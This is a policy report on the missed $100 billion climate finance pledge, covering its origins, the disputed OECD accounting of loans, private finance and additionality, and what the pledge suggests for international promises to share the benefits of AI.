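# The missed $100 billion climate finance pledge as a caution for AI commitments

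## What was promised in Copenhagen, and why did the money come late?

In December 2009, at the United Nations climate conference in Copenhagen, developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries cut their emissions and adapt to a warmer climate. This money is called climate finance, though governments have never agreed on a single definition of it. The developed countries missed the 2020 deadline. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that has tracked the pledge since 2015, calculates that the total first passed $100 billion in 2022, but critics dispute even that. The promise was large, public and impossible to enforce in any court. This report compares it with promises about artificial intelligence, such as to share its benefits with poorer countries or to develop it safely, because they are often large, public and unenforceable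 too.

### The text and its standing

In one sentence of paragraph 8 of the UNFCCC's *Copenhagen Accord* (2009), developed countries "commit to a goal of mobilizing jointly" $100 billion a year by 2020. (The UNFCCC is the 1992 UN climate treaty, under which countries hold yearly conferences known as COPs.) Much of this wording later caused trouble. Committing to a goal is weaker than committing to the money, and because the goal was joint, no country owed a stated part. Mobilising is also broader than paying, since the funding was to come from public and private sources, through single governments and international bodies, and from unspecified "alternative sources of finance". The sentence made the pledge conditional by placing it "in the context of meaningful mitigation actions and transparency on implementation", which tied the money to developing countries' efforts to cut emissions and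 report on them. The paragraph also requires funding to be "new and additional" and adds a nearer promise of almost $30 billion for 2010 to 2012.

The Accord had little legal weight. More than a hundred countries endorsed it, but others objected, and the conference's decision only "takes note" of it. *Where's the Money?* (Schalatek, Bird and Brown, 2010) called it a non-binding political agreement. A year later in Cancún, the conference formally recognised the $100 billion goal in nearly the same words. In Paris in 2015, the conference recorded that developed countries "intend to continue" the goal through 2025, and that all parties would agree a new goal of at least $100 billion before 2025.

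### Where the number came from

*From Lima to Paris* (Zou, 2015) reports that Christiana Figueres, then head of the UN climate secretariat, called the $100 billion "a political number" that somebody had pulled out of a hat. According to the trade site edie, Rachel Kyte of the World Bank similarly said that governments had "picked" it "out of the air".

Early in 2009 the economist Nicholas Stern estimated that rich countries would need to provide $130 billion a year in public money, and that carbon markets could add another $100 billion by the 2020s, according to *Designing a global agreement on climate change finance*, an account by LSE of its own professor's work. The G77, the negotiating bloc of developing countries, wanted 1% of rich countries' GDP, or roughly $400 billion a year. In June the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, offered $100 billion as a "working figure" to end what he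 called "a stand-off over hypothetical figures", according to Dialogue Earth's *UK proposes $100-billion climate fund*. The offer depended on large emission cuts by the major developing countries, as Mabey (2009) pointed out at the time in *Road to Copenhagen*. Ethiopia's prime minister, Meles Zenawi, then worked with Stern on a two-step version, $50 billion a year by 2015 and $100 billion by 2020, and took it to Copenhagen. The US secretary of state, Hillary Clinton, backed the $100 billion there in return for Chinese concessions on emissions transparency, according to Murray's *Clinton lifts Copenhagen gloom with support for $100bn climate fund*.

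The $100 billion figure was therefore a counter-offer, well below both the demand and the research estimates, and its main merit was that Washington and Brussels could accept it. Nobody calculated it by adding up what each treasury would pay. The final text also left out some useful parts of the earlier proposals. It dropped Meles's milestone for 2015 and two of Brown's ideas, which were to count no more than a tenth of existing aid promises and to put levies on aviation and shipping. *Rebuilding Confidence and Trust after the $100 billion* (Skounti and Erzini Vernoit, 2024), a study for the Moroccan climate think tank IMAL, describes both of Brown's ideas.

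### The OECD's count

The OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013-2022* (2024) covers 2013 to 2022, and its *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026) adds 2023 and 2024.

| Year | Total (US$ billion) | Public finance | Private finance mobilised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 52.4 | 37.9 | 12.8 |
| 2020 | 83.3 | 68.4 | 13.1 |
| 2021 | 89.6 | 73.1 | 14.4 |
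| 2022 | 115.9 | 91.6 | 21.9 |
| 2023 | 132.8 | about 104 | about 23 |
| 2024 | 136.7 | 101.6 | 30.5 |

Export credits make up the small remainder. The 2013 total is not strictly comparable with the later ones, because in 2015 the OECD changed how it measured private finance. "Mobilised" private finance means private investment that the OECD counts as drawn in by public money or guarantees.

Climate finance from development banks such as the World Bank rose from $34.3 billion in 2021 to $46.9 billion in 2022, which accounted for nearly half of the increase that took the total past $100 billion. In 2024 public finance shrank. Finance given directly by governments fell from $50.2 billion to $43.9 billion, according to Argus Media's *Rich nations beat $100bn climate finance goal in 2023-4* (2026), but the total still grew because private finance rose by a third. The goal expired at the end of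 2025, and figures for that year will not be available before 2027, when the OECD plans to publish its final report.

### Why it was late

Start with the word "jointly". A joint promise needs a rule of burden sharing, which says how much each contributor owes, and this one had none. ODI Global, a London think tank, has tried to supply the missing rule after the fact. In its scorecard for 2023, Pettinotti, Colenbrander and colleagues (2025), in *A fair share of climate finance?*, divide the $100 billion among 23 developed countries by three equally weighted measures: national income, carbon dioxide emitted since 1990, and population. Fifteen countries provided their share or more. These eight did not:

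| Country | Fair share (US$ billion) | Provided in 2023 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 44.73 | 18.41 | 26.32 |
| Spain | 3.47 | 1.94 | 1.53 |
| Australia | 3.01 | 1.69 | 1.32 |
| Italy | 4.66 | 3.40 | 1.26 |
| Canada | 4.29 | 3.39 | 0.90 |
| Greece | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| Portugal | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Ireland | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.11 |

The United States accounts for about four fifths of the combined shortfall. Even in a relatively good year, it provided 41% of its share. The whole world's gap to the target in 2021 was $10.4 billion, which the United States would probably have closed by providing anywhere near its share. However, no government has accepted the formula behind these shares, and one that gave less weight to the size of a country's economy or its past emissions would assign the United States a smaller share. The scorecard also counts loans at the full sum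 lent, which raises the scores of France (226% of its share) and Japan (210%), since both lend heavily and expect much of the money back. Still, the results support the complaint that a collective target let some countries sidestep their responsibilities year after year.

Governments also never agreed on what counted towards the $100 billion. *Rebooting a failed promise of climate finance* (2021), an article in *Nature Climate Change*, concluded that the pledge was so vague, and the claims made under it so questionable, that no one could know whether rich countries had delivered. The missing definition bears on the delay, because a ministry under pressure could raise its reported figure by relabelling existing aid or lending more, both of which are cheaper than new grants. Skounti and Erzini Vernoit recount that the World Resources Institute, a research organisation, looked at the first pledges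 in 2010 and already found "restated or renamed commitments made in the past" among them.

The pledge also set no targets for the seven years between the end of the early money in 2012 and the 2020 deadline. Developing countries hoped to get interim targets at the Doha conference in 2012 but didn't, and donors produced a roadmap only in 2016. For that roadmap, the OECD calculated that pledges made in 2015 would raise public finance from an average of $41 billion in 2013 and 2014 to $67 billion in 2020, close to the actual figure of $68.4 billion. That left about $33 billion to come from elsewhere, so private finance had to roughly double, but it was lower in 2020 than in 2017. On these numbers, donors delivered about the public money they had pledged by 2015, and the shortfall was in private finance, which depended on other people's investment decisions. Yearly targets might have exposed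 this while there was still time to act. The OECD published its figures about two years in arrears, so official confirmation that the 2020 goal had been missed came only in 2022.

No tax or levy backed the promise. Negotiators in Copenhagen left a panel to consider where the money would come from, and in practice the public share came mostly from foreign-aid budgets, which governments and parliaments renew or cut from year to year. American finance shows how unsteady this source is. It grew by just over $4 billion between 2022 and 2023 under President Biden, but Pettinotti and colleagues estimate that the later US retreat put around $11 billion of bilateral finance at stake. Skounti and Erzini Vernoit argue that the obstacle was political will rather than a lack of money, because the same governments found very large sums in other emergencies. That may well be right, but a promise is weak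 if it needs fresh political will at every budget.

Falling short carried no penalty beyond official expressions of regret, and some two dozen countries shared the embarrassment. In October 2021 Canada and Germany coordinated a delivery plan, which projected that the total would pass $100 billion in 2023. "The developed world did not deliver on the commitment," the German state secretary Jochen Flasbarth said at its launch (Worley, 2021, *$100B climate finance commitment won't be met until 2023*). Researchers at the think tank E3G noted that the plan did not accept responsibility for the whole gap since 2020, according to the World Economic Forum's *Failed climate finance goals could cast dark shadow over COP26* (2021). The Glasgow conference that autumn noted the failure "with deep regret", as did the Dubai conference in 2023.

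### What the pledge can take credit for

Recorded finance exceeded the target in each year from 2022 to 2024, and in 2024 it was more than a third above it. The shortfalls of 2020 and 2021 total about $27 billion and the surpluses of the next three years about $85 billion, so finance averaged nearly $112 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. Vulnerable countries had asked donors to make up the early shortfall later. By the OECD's figures, donors have done so, though they never agreed that they had to. Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, sees "clear commitment" in the result.

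It is much harder to say how much of the growth the pledge caused, since nobody can observe the same fifteen years without it. The pledge did provide a number to measure against, and the OECD's tracking, the roadmap and the delivery plan all exist because of it. The embarrassment of 2021 may also have helped bring about the money of 2022. Around the Glasgow conference, donor governments began pressing the development banks to expand their climate lending, though the US envoy John Kerry insisted that this should not require new money from donors. Bank finance jumped soon after, which is consistent with that explanation but does little to prove it.

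The OECD based its 2021 projections on the forward plans of donors and development banks, and the totals for 2022 to 2024 were well above those projections. When providers promised to catch up, they had therefore not planned much of the money that later met the target. It is fair to say that the pledge kept climate finance on the agenda and gave critics something to hold governments to, but it should not be credited with the whole rise of $84 billion since 2013, which also partly reflects the change in measurement.

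### Ambiguity and trust

Diplomats speak of "constructive ambiguity" when a vague phrase lets parties sign a text they read differently. Skounti and Erzini Vernoit argue that the pledge's ambiguity turned "toxic". They point to five questions it left open: whether the money had to be additional to existing aid, who owed what, how to divide the money between cutting emissions and adapting, how much could be loans, and which institutions should handle it. On each, the donors could choose the reading that suited them, and the recipients had to accept it. Because no country had been assigned a share, none had individually failed to meet one, and the blame fell on developed countries in general, including those that had paid.

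A more precise text might never have passed. Brown's more exact proposals did not survive, and the chair of the African heads of state supported the $100 billion in Copenhagen because an inadequate deal was, in his view, better than none. Skounti and Erzini Vernoit partly concede this when they write that papering over differences may work for negotiations, but their point is about what happens afterwards. The record mostly supports them on that, since by the time the money came, the argument had shifted to whether it was the right kind of money.

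Public statements show the loss of trust. The Alliance of Small Island States said in 2021 that the effect on trust "cannot be underestimated". Saleemul Huq, an adviser to vulnerable countries, said of developed countries that "their credibility is now shot". Before the Dubai conference, Axios reported in *A $100 billion pledge shows the broken promise of climate finance* that many nations thought the unmet pledge had to be resolved before other business could move. Germany's climate envoy, Jennifer Morgan, hoped that the OECD's early figures for 2022 would "build some confidence". The conference's incoming president, Sultan al-Jaber, called the news encouraging and continued to ask for the money.

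Mistrust made the talks more bitter and probably slower, but its effect on outcomes is less clear. Countries were still quarrelling when they agreed in 2022 to create a fund for loss and damage, meaning harm that climate change has already done, and when they agreed on a new finance goal in 2024.

### The goal that followed

The Baku conference set the new goal, the New Collective Quantified Goal (NCQG), in November 2024. The goal is "at least USD 300 billion per year by 2035", with developed countries "taking the lead". The conference also issued a non-binding call on "all actors" to enable an increase to $1.3 trillion a year from all sources.

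Pettinotti, Tan and Watson (2025), in *The New Collective Quantified Goal decision*, compare the new goal with the $100 billion pledge. The new goal came out of a more orderly process, with three years of open technical meetings, whereas the $100 billion was a political pledge led by a few developed countries. It also fixes some of the old faults. The text identifies which flows can count, the UNFCCC's finance committee will report on progress every two years from 2028, and a 2030 review offers a chance to correct course. Other faults remain, as the text sets no division between grants and loans, requires no proportion of public money, and keeps contributions from developing countries voluntary. Like the old pledge, the new goal names a single distant year and assigns no country a share.

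One of the fixes also makes the target easier to meet. All climate-related finance from development banks may now count, whereas the OECD's figures for the old goal included only the share it attributed to developed countries. The increase from $100 billion to $300 billion is therefore less than a tripling by the old accounting. Even $300 billion is less than the $455–584 billion a year that developing countries have costed as their needs by 2030.

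### Late 2026

Most of the multi-year pledges that individual governments had made towards the collective goal ran out in 2025. Gabbatiss (2026), in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*, an analysis for the news site Carbon Brief, found that only five countries had announced new ones, and that the United Kingdom was the only major donor among them. Pledged public finance has dropped from around $40 billion a year to $11.7 billion. Germany, France and Japan had yet to publish plans, and nobody expects one from the United States.

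Donors that haven't announced a pledge may still give money. Some spent without announcing anything in the past, and others gave more or less than they announced. But aid budgets also suggest that less money is coming. *The Climate Finance Files* (Rivera, McNair and Haro Ruiz, 2026) calculates that 64% of the climate finance governments gave directly in 2024 came from countries that have since cut their aid or plan to. Smaller targets have been missed too. The UN's Adaptation Fund fell short of its $300 million yearly fundraising goal in 2023, 2024 and 2025, according to *Climate Funds Pledge Tracker* (Thwaites, 2026).

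In 2025 the ODI researchers still thought the new goal was likely to be on track in 2030, mainly because of the development banks. That forecast now looks less reliable because, as Gabbatiss notes, the World Bank has abandoned its own climate finance goal.

The COP31 conference in Antalya, which ended on 22 November 2026, changed little. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the proposed political declaration collapsed when the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it. The main dispute was over fossil fuels. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), written for an advocacy network that sides with developing countries, says that many of those countries would have accepted the text despite its weakness on finance. Governments adopted decisions on narrower matters, including a work programme on climate finance,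 but did not decide on a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation.

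## Why is it disputed whether the pledge was kept?

The OECD's finding that developed countries reached $100 billion in 2022 depends on its accounting rules, and critics who apply other rules get much lower results. For 2024, the OECD counts $136.7 billion. Oxfam puts the value of the same finance at $32.5–44.5 billion, and ONE Data, part of the advocacy group ONE, can trace only $60.4 billion in public payments. These gaps come mostly from different choices about what to count, and little from calculation errors.

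### How the OECD counts

The OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013‑2024* adds together four kinds of money:

- Bilateral public finance ($43.9 billion in 2024) is what one government's aid agency or development bank gives, lends or invests in developing countries.
- Multilateral public finance ($57.7 billion) is developed countries' share of what international development banks and climate funds provide.
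- Export credits ($4.6 billion) are loans and guarantees from state agencies that help their own country's firms sell abroad, in this case mostly for renewable energy.
- Mobilised private finance makes up the other $30.5 billion.

Rich and poor countries own the development banks together, so the OECD counts only the share of each bank's climate finance that it attributes to developed countries. It bases that share on their capital and contributions, allowing for the bank's ability to borrow more on the markets. The share is 71% for the World Bank's main lending arm, 29% for the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and 100% for the European Investment Bank. In 2024 the development banks provided $71.3 billion of climate finance, of which the OECD counted $50.5 billion.

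The OECD counts private money only if it is part of the same transaction as the public money, for example when a development bank guarantees a private loan. If several public bodies back one project, each may claim only its own portion. The OECD leaves out private investment that followed from a change of policy.

The OECD counts loans at face value, meaning the full sum lent. Even when one country had split some of its loans into a gift part and a remainder, the OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013‑18* recorded both parts as loans again.

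The OECD defends its framework as consistent with the 2018 decision by the parties to the Paris Agreement on which sources and instruments countries should report. It has also kept the framework broadly the same since 2015, which makes years easier to compare. It attributes only part of the banks' finance because the goal covers only what developed countries provide or mobilise. These are reasonable grounds for a statistician, but they leave hard questions, such as how to count loans, to the negotiators. The Paris rules let countries report loans at face value and made the stricter alternative voluntary, which Oxfam blames on heavy resistance from developed countries.

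### Loans and gifts

Suppose a government lends $100 million for a solar plant at 2% interest, with the interest due every year and the whole sum due after ten years. Money that arrives later is worth less than money today. If we discount at 5% a year, the ten interest payments are worth about $15 million now and the final repayment about $61 million, which makes about $77 million before rounding. The lender has in effect given away the other $23 million. This is the loan's grant equivalent:

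grant equivalent = face value − present value of the repayments

At 5% interest, the repayments are worth exactly $100 million, so the grant equivalent is zero. The OECD counts $100 million in both cases, as it would for a $100 million gift. A donor that wants to report a large total while spending little therefore has a reason to lend.

Loans made up 67% of public climate finance in 2024, according to Eurodad's *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans*, and only about a quarter of the multilateral loans were concessional, meaning on easier terms than the market offers. Grants came to just under $30 billion, as ActionAid's Teresa Anderson pointed out in Climate Action Network's *OECD Climate finance report* (2026), a collection of campaigners' reactions. The OECD treats loans differently in its headline statistics on foreign aid. *The OECD's new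 way of counting ODA loans* (Zühr and Garret, 2019) explains that these statistics switched from face value to grant equivalents, starting with the 2018 data, to better show what the loans cost donors.

The best reply is that the borrower has the whole $100 million to build with, and that the pledge was only to "mobilise" money. Grant equivalents also measure the lender's sacrifice, which can be smaller than the borrower's gain. If a government would have to pay 10% on the market, borrowing the $100 million at 5% for ten years is worth about $31 million to it, even if the lender gives up nothing. This argument works well for a power station that earns its own repayments, but is much less convincing for a sea wall. *Seven charts showing how the $100bn climate-finance goal was met* (Gabbatiss, 2025) reports that more than half of the finance donors pledged to the least developed countries in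 2021 and 2022 was loans.

Grant equivalents also involve judgment, because someone must choose the discount rate. A 9% rate, which the OECD's aid statistics use for the poorest countries, raises the grant equivalent of the 2% loan from $23 million to $45 million.

### How much of it is about climate?

Many projects serve several purposes. Donors mark each one according to whether climate is its principal aim, a secondary aim or not an aim, and most count a fixed percentage of the funding for projects where it is secondary. Canada and New Zealand count 30%, while others count up to 100%, so a $100 million irrigation scheme with climate as a secondary aim could add $30 million or $100 million to the total, depending on the donor. ONE's *The Climate Finance Files Methodology*, from 2023, points out that the OECD introduced these markers in 1998 to identify relevant projects, not to measure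 money.

The markers also depend on donors' honesty. In a November 2026 study for ONE Data, Rivera and colleagues found that about half of the aid donors had marked purely for adaptation in 2024 went to projects whose descriptions mentioned no adaptation aim. A thin description doesn't prove much, so they read the donors' own documents for the 40 largest of these projects. Twenty-two of them, worth $2.8 billion, described no climate purpose. One was a $636 million toll-road tunnel in Indonesia financed by South Korea, which the OECD doesn't count among the developed countries that made the pledge. Without South Korea, the projects with no climate purpose still make up at least 15% of the adaptation-only aid that donors reported project by project.

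Other examples are weaker than they sound. Japan's railway loans, which critics often mention, made up 11% of all bilateral finance in 2021 and 2022, but railways do cut emissions. Japan also counted an $18 million loan to a gas company in Senegal, but Gabbatiss found that such fossil fuel projects made up less than 1% of the power-sector funding he identified in sub-Saharan Africa. The OECD excludes coal projects, and the development banks estimate each project's climate share, which is more careful than applying a fixed percentage.

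### Oxfam's estimate

Oxfam adjusts for both loans and climate content. The *Climate Finance Shadow Report 2025* (2025), by Oxfam and the aid organisation CARE, puts the real value of the finance for 2022 at $28–35 billion, against the OECD's $115.9 billion. *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update* (Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues, 2026) extends Oxfam's estimates to later years, with $31–42.5 billion for 2023 and $32.5–44.5 billion for 2024.

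They start from the OECD's own project database and keep only the share of multilateral finance attributed to developed countries. If climate is a project's principal aim, they count 85% to 100% of its finance, and if it is a secondary aim, usually 30% to 50%. They accept the development banks' own figures for climate content. They then count grants in full and loans at their grant equivalent, using a discount rate based on the lender's borrowing cost plus a margin for default risk. They count export credits, guarantees, shares in companies and private finance as zero.

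This method discounts the development banks' finance most heavily. It counts at most 22% of what they reported for 2024, compared with up to 64% of bilateral finance. In Oxfam's model, ordinary loans from the World Bank's main lending arm have a grant element of −4.6%, which means the bank is expected to gain slightly from them.

Oxfam's estimate depends less on the discount rate than on the decision to count some instruments as zero. Using the OECD's more generous aid rates would raise the 2024 estimate only to $36.6–49.3 billion. But a guarantee that never pays out, for example, may cost the donor little and still be the reason a wind farm exists. Oxfam's estimate is therefore a good measure of what climate finance cost the donors but a poor measure of how much the recipients could build with it.

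### New money or old aid?

The words "new and additional" in the Copenhagen text also appear in the 1992 climate treaty, as the Indian newspaper The Hindu notes. This requirement, known as additionality, is meant to stop donors from paying for solar panels with money they would otherwise have spent on clinics. The OECD's total includes climate finance without checking whether it meets this requirement.

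CARE tested whether climate finance added to aid or was diverted from it, using the old UN target that rich countries should give 0.7% of national income in aid. It found that only 7% of the climate finance reported from 2011 to 2020 came on top of that target. There are other signs of diversion. Rivera and colleagues calculate that climate projects took up about a fifth of rich countries' bilateral aid in 2024, up from an eighth in 2015. Oxfam and CARE report that the United Kingdom recently reclassified £1.7 billion of humanitarian and development work as climate finance.

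Nobody agreed on a baseline. CARE's is very demanding, because only four countries met the 0.7% aid target in 2024. A country that gave 0.3% and then added another 0.3% entirely for climate would get no credit. A softer test would compare each donor's other aid with its 2009 level, but that too requires guessing what the donor would have done without the pledge. The 7% figure therefore shouldn't be taken as the share of climate finance that is new. Still, under the pledge's wording, it was up to donors to show that the money was additional, and as a group they never have.

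### Credit for private investment

Private finance made up 22% of the 2024 total. In 2015, 112 campaign groups wrote to donor governments arguing that it shouldn't count at all, partly because it is hard to show that public money caused the investment. If a development bank lends $20 million to a wind farm and private investors put in $80 million, the investors may have needed the bank's loan to go ahead, or they may have been willing to invest anyway and just benefited from the cheap finance. The OECD's rules divide the credit among the public bodies involved, but they can't establish what the investors would have done alone.

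However, the Copenhagen text explicitly includes private sources, so anyone who excludes them is disputing the pledge's terms. The OECD also counts private finance more strictly than developed countries do. According to Oxfam and CARE, when those countries first published their own figures for mobilised private finance, the total was significantly higher than the OECD's.

Without private finance and export credits, the donors would have met the goal only one year later, because public finance alone first passed $100 billion in 2023. The margin is thin, though, and the OECD had to estimate one provider's bilateral finance for both 2023 and 2024.

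### Promises and payments

A commitment is money formally promised to a project, and a disbursement is money paid. The OECD's figures for development banks are all commitments, and its bilateral figures mix the two because countries may report either. One argument for using commitments is that they show what a donor decided in a given year, while disbursements for a dam follow the pace of construction. But a commitment can't fund a project if the money is never paid.

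Official databases often record payments without linking them to the original promise. Rivera and colleagues matched the two with record-linking software that the UK Ministry of Justice had built for court and prison data, and checked the matches against the banks' own payment records and a public register of aid projects. For 2024 they worked down from the OECD's total as follows:

| Step | US$ billion |
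|---|---|
| OECD total | 136.7 |
| Export credits and private finance, which have no payment records | −35.1 |
| Public finance | 101.6 |
| Finance missing from the providers' own project records | −11.9 |
| Commitments in excess of payments | −29.2 |
| Public finance traced to payments | 60.4 |

(The last figure is affected by rounding.)

These figures do not show that $41 billion of public money went missing. Donors have yet to pay about half of the $29.2 billion, or $13–16 billion, because they pay most of the money years after promising it and their promises have been growing. Four development banks publish no data on project payments, and ONE Data estimates that including them would raise the total to about $65 billion. The $11.9 billion is a mismatch between two sets of records and may or may not reflect real money.

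The researchers also followed up the 50 largest commitments from 2013 to 2019 that had no linked payment, worth $9.2 billion in total. About a fifth of this money had been paid in full under separate records, and another 22% had been partly paid. Almost a fifth had been cancelled or had never taken effect, and 13% was still largely unused. The records didn't show what had happened to the rest. Some promises do fail, but missing records make the number look higher than it is.

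The $60.4 billion is therefore a minimum for what donors paid. It also covers only public money, while the goal included private money. Adding back the $35.1 billion of export credits and private finance gives $95.5 billion, or about $100 billion with the estimate for the four banks. That sum is rough, because the OECD also records most of those items when investors commit the money, not when they pay it. On this basis, the donors were close to the goal in 2024.

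### India's count in 2015

These objections are older than the missed deadline. The OECD's *Climate Finance in 2013-14 and the USD 100 billion goal* (2015) gave preliminary totals of $52 billion for 2013 and $62 billion for 2014. Days before the Paris conference, India's Ministry of Finance published a discussion paper, *Climate Change Finance, Analysis of a Recent OECD Report*, which called those figures "deeply flawed and unacceptable". The paper argued for counting only money that had crossed a border, was new and additional, had passed independent checks, and amounted to a gift. It also disputed how the OECD attributed development banks' lending, arguing that these banks can borrow cheaply in large part because developing countries repay them so reliably.

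The paper is best known for the figure of $2.2 billion, but that is the total 17 special climate funds had paid out since they began, so it isn't comparable with a yearly total that includes ordinary aid and bank lending. The paper also reduces the $62 billion for 2014 to $31 billion by correcting for over-reporting. It then reduces this to $5.2 billion by counting only grant equivalents, to $3 billion by including only additional money, and to less than $1 billion by including only what was actually paid.

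These steps are mostly assumptions. The first relies on a keyword search of World Bank projects, which found at most $3.4 billion of climate-related lending where the bank had reported $9.4 billion. The paper doesn't show how it calculated the drop to $5.2 billion. The last step spreads one year's commitments over a project's life but ignores payments on earlier commitments. The paper's questions have proved more useful than its calculations, and Oxfam and ONE Data have since pursued several of them with much better data.

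### What "mobilise" was supposed to cover

| What counts | Latest figure (US$ billion) | Was the goal met? |
|---|---|---|
| All four components, as the OECD counts them | 136.7 (2024) | Yes, from 2022 |
| Public finance only, with loans at face value | 101.6 (2024) | Yes, from 2023 |
| Traced public payments, plus export credits and private finance | 95.5 to about 100 (2024) | Borderline in 2024 |
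| Traced public payments only (Rivera and colleagues) | 60.4 (2024) | No |
| Climate-specific grant equivalents (Kowalzig and colleagues) | 32.5–44.5 (2024) | No |
| Grants only | just under 30 (2024) | No |

The dispute is partly about facts that better records could settle, such as how many commitments turn into payments and how many adaptation projects have nothing to do with adaptation. But Kowalzig and colleagues object that the official figures don't show what donors gave up. They say they don't consider the figures erroneous, or inconsistent with how developed countries agreed to measure their progress.

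The deeper disagreement is about what rich countries owed. The pledge used the word "mobilise", which did not settle whether it was a target for investment or something closer to compensation for a problem that rich countries did most to cause. A loan at market rates and private funding for a wind farm both count towards an investment target, but money that the recipients must pay back hardly counts as compensation.

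The OECD has the better case about the amount if the pledge is judged only by its wording, which allowed private money and didn't require grants. On that reading, developed countries reached the sum two years late, or three years late if only public money counts. But the same paragraph said the funding would be new and additional, and nobody has shown that it was.

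## What does the pledge warn about promises to share the benefits of AI?

Governments, foundations and AI companies have promised poorer countries a share of AI's benefits, and most of these promises leave open the same questions the climate pledge did. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report for the research institute GovAI, defines benefit sharing as efforts to widen international access to AI's economic and social benefits. A donor can share the resources for building AI, such as computing power and data, or access to finished systems, or the money AI earns.

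### Who has drawn the comparison

Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended a global AI fund in 2024. Without such a fund, she said, "we risk going down the same route as we did with climate change". According to Inquirer's *UN wants global AI fund to help developing nations adapt to tech* (2024), which took the remark from the Guardian, she meant that rich countries had dealt with climate change but left the global South unable to do so. Her reported remark warns about setting up a fund too late, which is a different problem from promising a fund and not filling it, and it doesn't mention the $100 billion.

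Dennis and colleagues argue that countries offered a share of AI's benefits would probably doubt the offer, partly because rich countries have so often failed to keep their aid promises. They cite the UN's 0.7% aid target, which only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded in 2023. In one respect this precedent is more worrying than the $100 billion pledge. The aid target sets each country's share and the OECD has counted aid for decades, yet most countries still miss the target, so clear shares and careful counting are evidently not enough to produce the money.

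*Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford study, does mention $100 billion, but as a Green Climate Fund target and an example of good, predictable finance. The figure appears to be the joint pledge, misattributed to the fund, and the study's own annex records that late pledges delayed the fund's work. None of the three uses the missed $100 billion as a warning, so applying its lessons to AI is an inference.

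### What donors have promised and paid

The UN's proposed Global Fund for AI has the most detailed plan. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, governments asked Secretary-General António Guterres only for "innovative voluntary financing options" (United Nations, *Objective 5.9*). His response, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025), proposes a pooled fund that would start with $1–3 billion. Over two to four years, it would help a first group of countries reach a minimum level of skills, computing power, data and models.

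In February 2026 Guterres put the fund's target at $3 billion, which he said in a speech published by the United Nations was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. In July he said he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). The fund was still a proposal on 23 November, when he co-hosted an AI safety summit in Barbados, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports. So nobody has paid into it, and Guterres, its main advocate, leaves office at the end of December.

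The Barbados summit called on governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips for countries to share, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) noted before the summit that the organisers had planned for pledges but no negotiated outcome.

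A summit in Kigali in April 2025 proposed a larger sum, resolving to set up a $60 billion Africa AI Fund. Ten months later, Velasco and colleagues still called the fund "proposed" and reported no payments into it. In a newer plan, the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme are starting their AI 10 Billion Initiative in five countries and again aim to "mobilise" the money, according to Whitehead (2026), in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*. In November, the bank's former president, Akinwumi Adesina, suggested a further $10 billion fund to anchor a wider $50 billion, Whitehead (2026) reports in *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*.

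A smaller initiative, Current AI, already exists. Governments, foundations and technology companies launched it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with an initial $400 million for public datasets and open-source tools. Velasco and colleagues give that sum but don't say how much the partners have paid in or how much Current AI has spent.

In 2025 the United Nations reviewed the announcements made by then and found that several had no clear source of funds. Their coverage was also uneven. Even if the African fund reached every country on the continent, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might get nothing.

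The companies' own promises are mostly statements of purpose. OpenAI's charter lists "broadly distributed benefits" as its first principle, and Google DeepMind's mission is to ensure that AI benefits everyone. OpenAI once had a more exact rule that capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first round, and anything above the cap was to go to its non-profit parent. Dennis and colleagues reported in January 2025 that the company planned to drop the cap to attract investors, and it did so in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company instead. That stake may bring it more money sooner, but much less if profits become enormous, which is the case the cap was written for.

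### Five questions for a promise

The climate pledge had a deadline but didn't settle who owed what, in what unit, who would count it or what would happen if the pledge was missed. The table shows what the AI promises specify on these points. It includes a coalition of 60 organisations that the Gates Foundation set up in September 2026 to improve AI in neglected languages, described by Pollard (2026) in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*. "Not stated" means that the information is missing from the accounts by the UN, GovAI, Velasco and Pollard.

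| Promise | Who owes what? | By when? | In what unit? | Who counts? | What if it falls short? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund for AI (proposed) | Voluntary, no shares | No deadline for donors | Dollars | The fund, with independent evaluations | Nothing for donors |
| Africa AI Fund (proposed) | No shares stated | Not stated | Dollars | Not stated | Not stated |
| Current AI | $400 million jointly | Not stated | Dollars | Not stated | Not stated |
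| OpenAI's profit cap (abolished) | Returns above the cap | Once returns passed the cap | Dollars of profit | Not stated | Not stated |
| Language coalition | Each member's own commitments | Five years | People reached (over 3 billion) | A secretariat | The foundation may "nudge" partners |

The UN proposal is stricter with recipients than with donors. One of its options is to release money only when a country meets targets set in advance, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. A government that promises $200 million and sends $50 million faces no comparable consequence, yet the recipient may already have hired staff or signed contracts because of the promise. Dennis and colleagues warn that if a country plans around shared benefits and the donor then withdraws them, the country can end up more vulnerable than if it had never been offered any.

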